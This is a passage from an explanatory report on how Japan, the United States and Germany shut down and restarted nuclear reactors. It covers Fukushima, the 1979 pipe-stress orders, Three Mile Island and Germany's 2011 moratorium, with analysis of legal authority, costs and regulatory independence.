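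All five stops also followed a visible failure in service, so they provide little evidence of how regulators treat a fault that has not yet caused an accident. The relevant case is the MD-11's bearing defect, which Boeing described to operators in 2011 and which the aircraft flew with for another 14 years.

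## Japan's reactor shutdown after Fukushima

Japan's 54 nuclear reactors, which supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity, all shut down within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, although no authority ordered the whole fleet to stop. Each of the aircraft groundings, by contrast, began with an order from an official or a court.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's northeast coast sent a tsunami over the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water knocked out power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled, and some of the area is still unlivable, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026). Germany's government ordered its oldest reactors off within days of the accident, but Japan's reactors stopped for several separate reasons, most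 of which did not legally require a shutdown at the time.

### How the fleet ran down

Safety systems shut down 11 reactors at four plants on the northeast coast during the earthquake. Many others were already off for maintenance. The law required utilities to stop each reactor for inspection about every 13 months, and before 2011 a reactor normally returned to service a few months later. After the accident, the utilities kept stopping reactors on schedule but did not restart them. On that schedule, every reactor would be offline in little more than a year without any further decision.

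By early July 2011, more than two-thirds of the reactors were offline. Insurance Journal reported that the utilities were reluctant to restart them because of public anxiety and protests. The utilities also wanted the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town's mayor. No law requires that consent, as the industry association JAIF notes, but companies seek it because they have signed safety agreements with the local authorities and will need their cooperation for later changes to the plant.

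| What kept reactors off | From | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake and tsunami damage | March 2011 | None needed |
| Prime minister's request, Hamaoka only | May 2011 | None |
| Local consent | Throughout | Custom, supported by local agreements |
| Stress tests | July 2011 | Government policy, no new statute |
| New safety standards | July 2013 | Binding on every reactor |
| Court injunctions | 2015 | Binding on the reactors named |

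### The request to close Hamaoka

On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that he had asked Chubu Electric, the utility for the Nagoya region, to stop every reactor at its Hamaoka plant. The plant lies on the coast southwest of Tokyo, where a government research body put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 within 30 years at 87 per cent. Kan wanted it closed until it had a seawall and other defences. When a journalist asked what law the request rested on, Kan answered that there was none, according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office, and added, "I have simply made a request." He said he would keep trying to persuade the company if it refused.

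The government could suspend a plant that broke the technical standards, but it did not accuse Hamaoka of doing so. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator at the time, had just reviewed emergency measures at all plants and found no problems at Hamaoka. Three days after the request, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano called it a "political judgment" made in addition to NISA's checks (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2011). Edano also said that the government had not told local residents beforehand, to keep the news from leaking.

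Chubu's board met on Saturday 7 May without reaching a decision, then agreed on Monday to Kan's request to halt the Hamaoka reactors. "Although it is a request, it carries the weight close to an order," a senior company official said in *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. The company lost about 3,500 megawatts of capacity in a region full of car factories. It maintained that the plant was safe. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down*, the company reasoned from the worst tsunami on record there, in 1854, that water would reach no more than 6 metres above sea level, while the site stood at 6 to 8 metres behind dunes of 10 to 15 metres.

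TEPCO had reasoned in much the same way. It had designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the 2011 tsunami was more than twice as high. In 2012 a government panel estimated that the worst-case tsunami at Hamaoka would reach around 20 metres, well above the dunes. Kan was therefore probably right about the seawall, but the 87 per cent figure was weaker evidence than it looked. In April 2011 the seismologist Robert Geller had argued in *Nature* that official hazard forecasts had concentrated on the Tokai region, where Hamaoka is, while the deadliest earthquakes of recent decades struck elsewhere.

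Shutting down a reactor also reduces risk more slowly than grounding an aircraft. Edano acknowledged that the risk just after the shutdown would be much the same as just before, because the fuel stays hot. The benefit would come after a year or two of cooling. Edano still thought the shutdown worthwhile because the seawall would take at least two years to build.

The restart condition was unclear from the beginning. Kan spoke of earthquakes as well as tsunamis, but the document that the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, gave Chubu mentioned only tsunami defences. When asked which condition applied, Edano said that the government would at least have to check the plant's safety again. Chubu's president intended to restart once the tsunami work was done, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Hamaoka nuclear reactors will be shut down* (2011). The company finished the main works, including a 22-metre-high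 wall, in 2016 and 2017. By then it also had to satisfy a new regulator applying new standards, and Hamaoka has not restarted.

Edano insisted that the request concerned only Hamaoka and did not imply a change in nuclear policy. But NISA had cleared Hamaoka through the same procedure it used for every other plant. Governors elsewhere therefore had reason to ask why they should accept NISA's approval if it was not enough at Hamaoka.

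### Stress tests and the governors

In June 2011 Kaieda declared that idle reactors were safe to restart and asked the governors to agree. The mayor of Genkai, a town on the southern island of Kyushu, endorsed the restart of two reactors. On 6 July the government abruptly announced stress tests for all plants, to examine how a reactor would cope with events worse than it was designed for. Kaieda said that he still considered the plants safe and that the tests were meant to reassure residents. The governor of Saga, Genkai's prefecture, put off a decision until the results were in. The mayor then withdrew his approval. It also came out that Kyushu Electric had asked employees to pose as ordinary citizens and send messages supporting the restart to a televised briefing.

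*Nuclear Power in Japan*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, describes how the tests worked. In the first stage, operators started from an extreme condition, such as a reactor at full power with its spent-fuel pools full, and simulated earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of outside power. They traced each sequence of failures to find out how severe an event would have to be to damage the fuel. The second stage looked for "cliff edges", points in a sequence after which nobody could prevent a serious accident. Only the first stage was a condition of restarting. NISA reviewed the results first, followed by the Nuclear Safety Commission and then the prime minister's office. Local authorities then had to agree.

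The tests measured a plant's margin but set no pass mark, so ministers had to decide whether the margin was large enough. By late March 2012 NISA had received results for 17 reactors and approved three. Meanwhile, the reactors still running shut down as their inspections came due. The last, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025).

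### The restart at Ohi

Japan's first period with no reactors running lasted two months. Kansai Electric, which serves Osaka and Kyoto, had relied on reactors for nearly half its electricity and forecast a shortfall of about 15 per cent for the summer of 2012. In April NISA drew up 30 provisional safety measures, and the government approved the restart of two reactors at Kansai's Ohi plant after a series of meetings between senior ministers. The government then pressed the governor of Fukui prefecture and the mayor of Ohi to agree. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda, Kan's successor, told the public that society could not function without nuclear power. Tens of thousands of people protested outside his office.

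Both reactors restarted in July. The parliamentary inquiry into the accident published its report that same week, and NISA's replacement did not yet exist. Ministers had in effect set a standard in a few weeks and judged the two reactors against it themselves. The reactors ran without a serious accident until September 2013, but great earthquakes are so rare that this is little evidence the reactors could have withstood one. When they stopped for maintenance, Japan again had no reactors running, and none restarted until August 2015.

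The government's position on nuclear power changed several times. In September 2012 a ministerial council recommended a phase-out by around 2040, but after businesses protested, the cabinet backed away from it within days. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which was much keener on restarts, won the election that December. Even so, it took another 32 months for a reactor to start under the new rules, because by then ministers no longer made that decision.

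### A regulator outside the ministry

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The ministry's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy acknowledges this in *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* and presents the separation of regulation from promotion as a lesson of the accident.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, with powers to demand documents, called the accident man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The inquiry found that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission had decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked the operators to write the justification. It also found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that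 a tsunami higher than the site could cut all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but NISA did not make TEPCO act. That same year, NISA had asked operators to check old plants against new earthquake guidelines, and TEPCO had put off finishing the work until 2016.

The last example was partly a legal problem. NISA could apply new standards to new plants, but for existing ones it mostly relied on the operators' cooperation. Parliament changed that in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened that September. The NRA has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry but does not take instructions from it. The revised reactor law requires operators to keep existing plants in line with current standards, which engineers call "backfitting", and allows the NRA to order a plant that falls short to stop or make changes.

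The NRA's standards took effect in July 2013, 28 months after the accident. They require stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, backup power in places that a flood cannot reach, and equipment to limit an accident once the fuel has begun to melt. Operators also have to consider volcanoes, tornadoes, forest fires and deliberate aircraft crashes. The shutdown had begun as a series of individual hesitations, but from then on no idle reactor could lawfully restart without passing a review.

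In 2019 the NRA used its power over existing plants to order Kansai Electric to prepare seven reactors for heavier ash from a dormant volcano. All seven had already passed its review, and it let them run in the meantime. But the same year it refused to extend the deadline for backup control facilities that would keep a reactor safe after a terrorist attack, so several reactors had to shut down, some for months.

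Supporters of nuclear power think the NRA is too slow. It first expected reviews to take about six months, but the Tomari 3 review took 12 years. When Prime Minister Fumio Kishida wanted faster restarts in 2022, the NRA's chairman said this was unworkable because operators had to prove that their plants could withstand natural forces. Opponents point to the commissioners' vote in February 2023 to approve rules allowing some reactors to run for more than 60 years. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist among them, voted against the rules and said the change had nothing to do with new safety knowledge. The NRA is clearly more independent than NISA was. The long reviews are harder to judge, because both the regulator's caution and the operators' poor evidence contributed to the delay.

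### Sendai 1, from application to restart

The Sendai plant is on the southwest coast of Kyushu, far from the 2011 earthquake. Its first reactor stopped for a routine inspection in May 2011 and stayed off. Kyushu Electric applied for a review in July 2013, as soon as the standards took effect.

A review has three parts: the basic design, the detailed construction plan, and the rules for operating the plant safely. The most disputed item is usually the design earthquake, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. Kyushu Electric proposed a peak acceleration of 540 gal (a gal is one centimetre per second squared) but accepted 620 after the NRA objected. In March 2014 the NRA moved Sendai to the front of the queue. It approved the basic design that September, and the city and the governor consented within two months. The NRA approved the other two parts in March and May 2015, inspectors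 checked the finished work, and the reactor started on 11 August 2015.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a TEPCO reactor on the Sea of Japan coast, applied only two months after Sendai 1 but took far longer.

| Step | Sendai 1 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | July 2013 | September 2013 |
| Basic design approved | September 2014 | December 2017 |
| Construction plan approved | March 2015 | October 2020 |
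| Operating rules approved | May 2015 | October 2020 |
| Governor's consent | November 2014 | November 2025 |
| Restart | August 2015 | January 2026 |
| Total | 25 months | 12 years and 4 months |

TEPCO's reactor had passed every part of the review by late 2020. But in 2021 the NRA banned the company from operating the plant because of security failures, including broken intruder detectors, and did not lift the ban until December 2023. The governor then took almost two more years to approve the restart.

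Sendai 1 also shut down again after its restart. In March 2020 it became the first reactor to stop for missing the anti-terrorism deadline, and it stayed off for about eight months.

### Courts and the first refusal

Residents can ask a Japanese court to stop a reactor that endangers them, even if the regulator has approved it. On 14 April 2015, the Fukui District Court blocked the restart of the Takahama 3 and 4 reactors because it found the NRA's standards too lenient. Eight days later, a court in Kagoshima rejected a similar request to block the Sendai plant's restart and found the same standards reasonable. JAIF reported that Fukui's governor consented to the Takahama restart that December, while the injunction was still in force. The court lifted the injunction two days later.

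Takahama 3 started in January 2016. In March another court, in neighbouring Shiga prefecture, ordered Takahama 3 and 4 to be shut down. It was the first injunction against a reactor already running, and a higher court overturned it a year later. Courts also stopped Ikata 3, on the island of Shikoku, twice, once because of the risk from a volcano 130 kilometres away. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that in May 2022 the Sapporo District Court ruled against restarting the three Tomari reactors, which were still under review.

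Most of the injunctions were overturned on appeal, so they have delayed restarts more than prevented them. But a court order is harder for a utility to plan for than a review, because it can come at any time, from any of several courts, and takes effect immediately.

In 2024 the NRA refused a restart application for the first time. Japan Atomic Power had applied in November 2015 to restart Tsuruga 2, which had been off since May 2011. Geologists suspected that a fault near the reactor was active and ran beneath it, and the standards forbid important buildings above an active fault. The review stalled in 2020, when the NRA found that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its drilling records. In July 2024 the NRA's experts concluded that the reactor did not meet the standards, and the commissioners formally rejected the application that November. The NRA could go 12 years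 without refusing an application because reactors stay off until their reviews are finished.

### What the shutdown cost

Japan replaced most of the lost electricity by burning more imported gas, oil and coal. The government put the extra fuel bill at 2.3 trillion yen in the year to March 2012, 3.1 trillion the next year and 3.6 trillion the year after, about 9 trillion yen in all. Three trillion yen was about 0.7 per cent of Japan's economy. Fossil fuels' share of electricity rose from 62 to 88 per cent over four years, and greenhouse gas emissions in the year to March 2014 were the highest since records began in 1990.

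These fuel figures assume that fossil fuel plants replaced all of the reactors' former output, at each year's prices. This probably overstates the cost, because total electricity demand fell after 2011 and some of the output needed no replacement. The yen also lost nearly a fifth of its value against the dollar between 2012 and 2013, which raised the bill without any change in the number of idle reactors. And 10 of the 54 reactors were at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, which would have stayed shut under any policy. The figures are still the right order of magnitude. The ministry's other estimate, 9.2 trillion yen by April 2013, is hard to reconcile with them.

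The cost of generating electricity was up by more than half in the year to March 2013, from 8.6 to 13.5 yen per kilowatt-hour. Households' energy spending rose by an average of 13.7 per cent over four years. Utilities that restarted reactors also spent between $700 million and $1 billion on each to meet the new standards.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions and much less in others, depending largely on how heavily the local utility had relied on reactors. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and whether deaths in cold weather rose more where prices had risen more. In the 21 large cities they studied, which held 28 per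 cent of Japan's population, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. The same rate nationwide would mean about 4,500 deaths. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident, in which most deaths came from the evacuation.

Cold homes do kill people, mostly the elderly, and the study's use of regional price differences is a reasonable way to separate the effect of prices from national trends. But the regions that lost the most nuclear power also differed in other ways, including how much electricity the government asked the public to save. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka studied that campaign in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) and found that it raised deaths in very hot weather because people used less air conditioning. They attributed most of the fall in electricity use to the appeals, not to money. Many Japanese homes also heat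 with kerosene, whose price depends on oil, not on reactors. The nationwide figure rests on the assumption that the rest of the country responded as the big cities did.

A more basic objection is that the shutdown's deaths should not be compared with the accident's, because the deaths at Fukushima had already happened and restarting reactors could not have undone them. Judging the shutdown requires comparing the deaths from higher electricity prices with the deaths that another accident might have caused, weighted by the chance of one happening before the plants were improved. Nobody has a reliable figure for that chance. The study also leaves out deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more coal and oil, which would count against the shutdown. On this evidence, the shutdown probably caused some deaths, but the number is very uncertain, and a subsidy for winter heating could have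 prevented many of them without restarting any reactors.

After the accident, nobody could trust the approvals given by NISA, the nuclear regulator, so there was a good case for keeping reactors off while a new regulator wrote new standards. But the government never ranked the plants by danger. A reactor on a sheltered coast stayed off as long as one facing a major fault, and Japan paid for fuel to replace the power from both.

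### Fifteen reactors back by 2026

By late 2026 utilities had restarted 15 of the original 54 reactors and permanently closed 21, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants. Many of the other 11 closed reactors were small and nearly 40 years old, and upgrading them would have cost more than they were worth. The remaining 18 had been off for more than a decade. The restarted reactors do not all run at once. Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection* describes one that was off from June to October 2026 for a routine inspection.

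Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of Japan's electricity. The government wants about 20 per cent by 2040, partly because it expects AI data centres to raise demand. In July 2026 it announced a policy of building two to five replacement reactors for the 2040s, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was the first TEPCO reactor to restart since the accident. To win local agreement, the national government offered to pay for evacuation roads and widened the area eligible for its financial support from 10 to 30 kilometres around a plant. TEPCO promised 100 billion yen for local businesses and jobs. JAIF reported that the governor of Niigata, Hideyo Hanazumi, said risk can never be zero but "vague anxieties" were no reason to block a restart. The prefectural assembly endorsed the restart in December 2025 as part of a vote on the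 local budget, according to Bloomberg's *Japan's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Gets Formal Restart Approval* (2025). The plant's storage pools for spent fuel will be full in about five years, and Japan still has no permanent site for the waste.

The neighbouring unit 7 remains off because TEPCO has not finished the unit's anti-terrorism facility. Nuclear Engineering International reported that TEPCO expected to complete it in August 2029, but in November 2026 the company announced a further delay of more than a year (Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026)).

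The prospect of a restart at Hamaoka has collapsed. Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart units 3 and 4, but in January 2026 it admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data to suit itself. The company had told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and designed for the one closest to the average. But its employees first picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others to make it look average, as Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports. A committee of outside lawyers found misconduct of this kind, or false explanations, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments it examined.

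The committee traced the falsification back to 2012 at the latest. It suspected that employees had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, and found that managers had dismissed whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu lost money every month the reactors were off, and the restart depended on its own staff's calculations. Kyushu Electric had accepted a stronger design earthquake and restarted first, while Chubu tried to keep its own as low as it could. The NRA depended on Chubu for much of the evidence it was judging, as the FAA did with Boeing.

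In July 2026 the NRA said that Chubu had tried to conceal data after the investigation began. In September the company withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. It then announced a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). On 26 November it gave the industry minister a reform plan and disciplined seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). The NRA's staff have reportedly placed the affair in the most serious of four categories and are expected to propose a penalty before the end of the year (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). Kan had asked for a pause until the plant had better defences. More than 15 years later the seawall is finished, but Chubu has no pending application to restart the reactors.

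## Partial nuclear shutdowns in the United States and Germany

After Fukushima, Japan kept each idle reactor off until a new regulator had reviewed it. American and German authorities have at times stopped some reactors and let the others run, so they had to decide which ones shared a defect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to do this twice in the spring of 1979, first because of an error in a computer program and then because of the accident at Three Mile Island. Germany's government had to do it in March 2011, within days of the Fukushima accident. The NRC responded to Fukushima by ordering new equipment while every American reactor kept running.

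### An error in a computer program, March 1979

Nuclear plant designers must show that the cooling pipes will survive the strongest earthquake they expect at the site. An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once, and each direction contributes to the load at each point. The peak loads rarely coincide, and each can push either way, so engineers who know only their sizes cannot assume that one cancels another. They usually combine the peaks by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, had used a program that added the loads with their plus and minus signs. For peak loads of +4 and −3, the usual method gives 5, but adding them gives 1. According to Devanney, in *without regard to economic and social*, the program had put earthquake loads at between a third and a sixth of their proper values.

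The NRC had no specific guidance on combining such loads until December 1974, and its staff did not then go back to check older plants. The error surfaced in 1978 because some valves at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania were heavier than the design assumed, and Stone & Webster's engineers got different stresses when they checked the pipes with a newer program. A chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress shows how slowly the explanation emerged. The plant's owner, Duquesne Light, first blamed hand calculations, then withdrew that report, and on 6 December told the NRC that it had fixed the problem. An NRC inspector kept asking why the two programs disagreed, and two NRC offices passed his question between them for several weeks. Stone & Webster considered its calculations proprietary and declined to send a copy, but agreed to bring them to a meeting on 8 March 1979. The NRC's staff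 had believed that both programs were sound until they learned at the meeting how the older one added up the loads.

On 9 March Stone & Webster identified four more reactors with the same problem: FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Duquesne Light acted first, idling Beaver Valley for the weekend, while NRC engineers went to Boston to watch the recalculation. By 12 March the engineers had confirmed stresses above the allowed limits in the pipes themselves. Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, proposed closing all five reactors on 13 March, and the commissioners agreed that day. The owners had 48 hours to shut down. The NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explained that they then had to show cause why the reactors should not stay shut until the owners had redone the analysis and made any changes it called for. All five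 were in cold shutdown by the night of 15 March, including Surry 2, which had already been off for repairs.

No pipe had broken, but Denton was concerned that a single earthquake could both break the cooling system and disable the emergency cooling meant to protect against such a break. He told Congress that the chance of an earthquake exceeding the design level was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. Over five months, that comes to between 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 24,000 for each plant.

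Those odds understate the danger if weaker earthquakes could also have damaged the pipes. At Beaver Valley, a later analysis found that about 95 per cent of the calculated stresses and loads would have stayed within limits in the full design earthquake. The rest might have exceeded them in shaking less than half as strong, which the NRC expected at intervals of hundreds of years or more. But a pipe doesn't necessarily break when it exceeds a limit, and Denton testified that nuclear plants had safety margins 8 to 20 times those of hospitals and schools. So the immediate risk was probably small, but on 13 March nobody could show how small, and the NRC put the burden of proof on the owners.

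A magnitude 4.0 earthquake shook Maine Yankee a few weeks later, without damage. Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* joked that the NRC had guessed right for once. The plant was designed for a stronger earthquake, so the tremor did not test the disputed pipes.

Stone & Webster's witnesses told Congress that the NRC could have lowered the reactors' power, set up an earthquake watch or added staff. The commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, rejected all three. He said lower power would not have reduced the temperature or pressure in the pipes, nobody could forecast earthquakes, and more operators would not have made the pipes stronger.

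### Which reactors had the error

The NRC based its list on Stone & Webster's account of which plants the firm had analysed with the program, and did not test each plant before closing it. At Maine Yankee, the staff first thought Stone & Webster had used the faulty method extensively, then found that it affected only 19 lines.

On 14 April the NRC asked the other plants whether their designers had added loads in the same way. By October it had found the method in 25 operating reactors, including the original five, according to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*. It ordered none of the other 20 to close. Two at Brunswick in North Carolina, where designers had used the method extensively, shut down voluntarily. At most of the others, designers had used it on only a few systems, and the reactors did not have to stop. How the NRC treated a reactor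 depended partly on when it learned that the method had been used there. By the time it learned about the later cases, engineers had begun to get reassuring results from the first five reactors, which may explain the milder response.

Regulators also ordered shutdowns so that operators could inspect pipes for cracks. In September 1974, small cracks caused a leak at Dresden 2, a reactor in Illinois, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, gave 21 similar plants 60 days to shut down and check for similar cracks. Early in 1975, Dresden's operator found cracks in larger pipes in the emergency cooling system. The NRC, then only a few days old, ordered 23 reactors to shut down at once, as Walker's history *Three Mile Island* recounts. In October, a study group concluded that such cracks were very unlikely to become a major hazard as long as operators kept finding and replacing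 the damaged pipes.

In July 1983 the NRC gave the operators of five reactors 30 days to shut them down for inspection, because at least 11 other reactors had developed dangerous cracks (The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*). The operators had refused repeated requests to shut down voluntarily, according to an unnamed source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close*. The NRC had much better evidence than in 1979, because it had sampled similar reactors and found damage.

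### The complaints about oil

The pipe-stress orders came during an oil crisis, after the Iranian revolution had cut exports. Four of the five reactors were in areas where utilities would mostly burn oil to replace the power. Denton acknowledged this but said the NRC was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety rules, according to the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979).

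A week after the orders, Virginia's attorney general, Marshall Coleman, wrote to Hendrie. He estimated that closing Surry cost $12 million a month and warned that power cuts would themselves endanger health (Coleman 1979). He asked for a separate review of Surry, arguing that its soft soil would cushion it against an earthquake, whereas Beaver Valley stood on bedrock. Both plants stood on soil, however, and the NRC noted that the soil at Beaver Valley could amplify the shaking. Coleman had a stronger point when he asked how likely a damaging earthquake was. Surry's owner estimated about once in 12,000 years, while the NRC's shortest estimate for the design earthquake there was once in 500 years.

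The day after the orders, Commissioner John Ahearne asked how far the NRC could weigh oil against safety. Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, passed on the lawyers' view that the commission had neither the authority nor the competence to consider the demand for imported oil. They thought it could consider cost only when deciding on safety measures beyond the minimum standard, but that it had great latitude over timing. If it found that the reactors could run without undue risk, it could let them operate through peak demand and have repairs made later. The NRC never made that finding. Kenneke reported that neither the staff nor the owners were comparing the risk of running the reactors with the cost of keeping them off, partly because nobody could predict what a severe earthquake would do.

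### How the five came back

Owners knew from the beginning that to restart they had to recalculate the stresses with a sound program and correct anything that exceeded the limits. The NRC checked the replacement programs by giving the companies standard piping problems that Brookhaven National Laboratory had solved independently. The companies then had more than 200 computer runs to redo, nearly all of them at Stone & Webster's offices.

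| Reactor | Analyses to redo | Cost of replacement power | Order lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 5 computer runs | $450,000 a day | 24 May |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 69 piping systems | $160,000 a day | August |
| FitzPatrick | 95 computer runs | $330,000 a day | 14 August |
| Surry 1 | 48 computer runs | $340,000 a day | Late August |

At those rates, the closures cost about $160 million in replacement power. Beaver Valley's closure was the cheapest because its owners could burn coal instead. In April the NRC's staff expected three of the four to restart by early June if nothing went wrong, but all three took until August.

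Some of the delay came from the owners' reluctance to modify the piping. When a calculation showed too much stress, they tried a more refined calculation before strengthening anything. Kenneke thought they feared that new hardware would count as a change to the plant and require a public hearing before restart. The repairs were small compared with the work of finding out which ones were necessary. Maine Yankee's owner concluded that the plant needed no modifications. At Beaver Valley, by one count, engineers had to modify six pipe supports, add three shock absorbers and reinforce at least one joint.

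### Three Mile Island and the reactors of the same maker

On 28 March 1979, less than two weeks after the five reactors had cooled, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped. Babcock and Wilcox, the smallest of the four American reactor manufacturers, had built the reactor, the undamaged one next to it, and seven others still operating elsewhere.

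The NRC initially let most of these reactors run. It sent operators instructions on handling a loss of feedwater, the event that had started the accident. It also changed the pressure settings so that the reactors would shut down automatically sooner and their relief valves would open less often. After its staff finished a wider review in late April, the owners agreed to shut down all seven, and the NRC made the agreements binding by order in May. The reactors restarted between May and July, after changes to equipment and training. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut down until October 1985.

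Senator Gary Hart asked why the NRC had closed five reactors within days over a hypothetical earthquake but had let Babcock and Wilcox reactors run for weeks after a real accident. The NRC answered that a single earthquake could defeat the safety systems at the five, while the accident had required several failures and mistakes in a particular order. It judged a repeat unlikely in the very short term. That answer is less convincing because the sequence had happened before. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock and Wilcox reactor in Ohio, and its operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power. After two such sequences in 18 months among nine reactors, the chance of a third was hardly remote, though the new instructions did reduce it.

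The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences for new reactors. Denton favoured a temporary halt while the staff worked out what changes the accident required, and the commission later adopted the pause as policy. The pause kept completed plants from starting up but did not apply to the about 70 reactors that already had licences. The NRC ended the pause in stages. In February 1980 it allowed a reactor at Sequoyah in Tennessee to load fuel and test at low power, and that August it granted a full-power licence to North Anna 2 in Virginia.

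President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The commission found serious faults in the NRC and the industry, and its members debated a moratorium on new construction permits. Most of them supported some version of a moratorium, but they did not agree on what it should cover or what would end it, and no version won a majority. Their October 1979 report instead urged the NRC to decide case by case, after considering new safety improvements, the operator's competence and local emergency plans.

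Existing reactors of every make had to adopt a first set of improvements by 1 January 1980 or face closure. The NRC gave plants that already planned to shut down that month, for refuelling or other reasons, until the end of January. Before setting the deadline, it consulted the Department of Energy, which worried about the electricity supply in three regions, including Florida (NRC). NRC officials had said in March 1979 that they could not consider effects on the electricity supply, but they had more discretion in setting a deadline than in responding to a finding that a reactor was unsafe.

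### New equipment after Fukushima

An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that running reactors posed no imminent risk. The NRC therefore chose deadlines over closures. On 12 March 2012 it issued three orders:

| Requirement | Reactors covered |
|---|---|
| Portable pumps, generators and plans to keep fuel cool after a loss of all normal power | All |
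| Better instruments for measuring the water level in spent-fuel pools | All |
| Reliable vents to relieve pressure in the containment | 31 boiling-water reactors with two types of containment, including the type used at Fukushima |

Operators had to submit plans by February 2013 and finish within two refuelling cycles, or by the end of 2016 at the latest. The NRC later extended the schedule for the vents when it decided the vents also had to work after the fuel had melted. The NRC sorted reactors by the function that had failed at Fukushima. Any plant can lose power, so all plants had to buy pumps and generators, but only reactors with certain containments needed the new vents. The NRC separately told every operator to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards, because those depend on the site.

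This was much cheaper than a shutdown, but it let plants operate for several years with protection that the NRC itself considered inadequate for the long term. It also gave the industry time to contest later requirements. In January 2019 the NRC's three Republican commissioners voted to make some further measures against extreme natural events voluntary, and its two Democrats dissented, according to DeStefano's article *NRC to Nuclear Plant Owners*, published by the Sierra Club, which campaigns against nuclear power.

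### Germany's three-month moratorium

In March 2011, Germany's 17 reactors supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. The previous autumn, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended their operating lives by an average of 12 years. On 14 March, three days after the earthquake in Japan, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day, after meeting the premiers of the states with nuclear plants, she announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for the same period. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was newer but had been offline for most of the time since a transformer fire in 2007, and it stayed offline.

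The German government chose the seven reactors by age. All had started operating by the end of 1980, the cut-off that the 2010 law had used to give older reactors a shorter extension. Nobody had found a defect common to all seven but absent from the newer reactors. Age is a reasonable rough guide to how well a plant can withstand an aircraft crash, since later designs had thicker walls, but it is a poor guide to how well it can withstand flooding or the loss of power, which had caused the accident in Japan.

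In Germany, the states supervise reactors on the federal government's behalf. The federal environment ministry asked them to act under section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a supervisor temporarily halt a plant that breaches the law or its licence, or that may endanger people through radiation. Without alleging a breach, the ministry argued that events in Japan had created a suspicion of danger, and that the states could act on it as a precaution while experts reviewed the plants.

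Baden-Württemberg, which had two of the seven reactors, was due to elect a new parliament on 27 March. A newspaper obtained minutes of a meeting on 14 March at which the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, reportedly told industrialists that the coming elections were putting pressure on politicians and that their decisions were not always rational. The industry association said the minutes were wrong. Merkel's party lost the state after 58 years in power, and the Greens took over its government. The election probably explains the speed of the moratorium better than its outcome, since the government went further after the vote, when it had nothing left to gain there.

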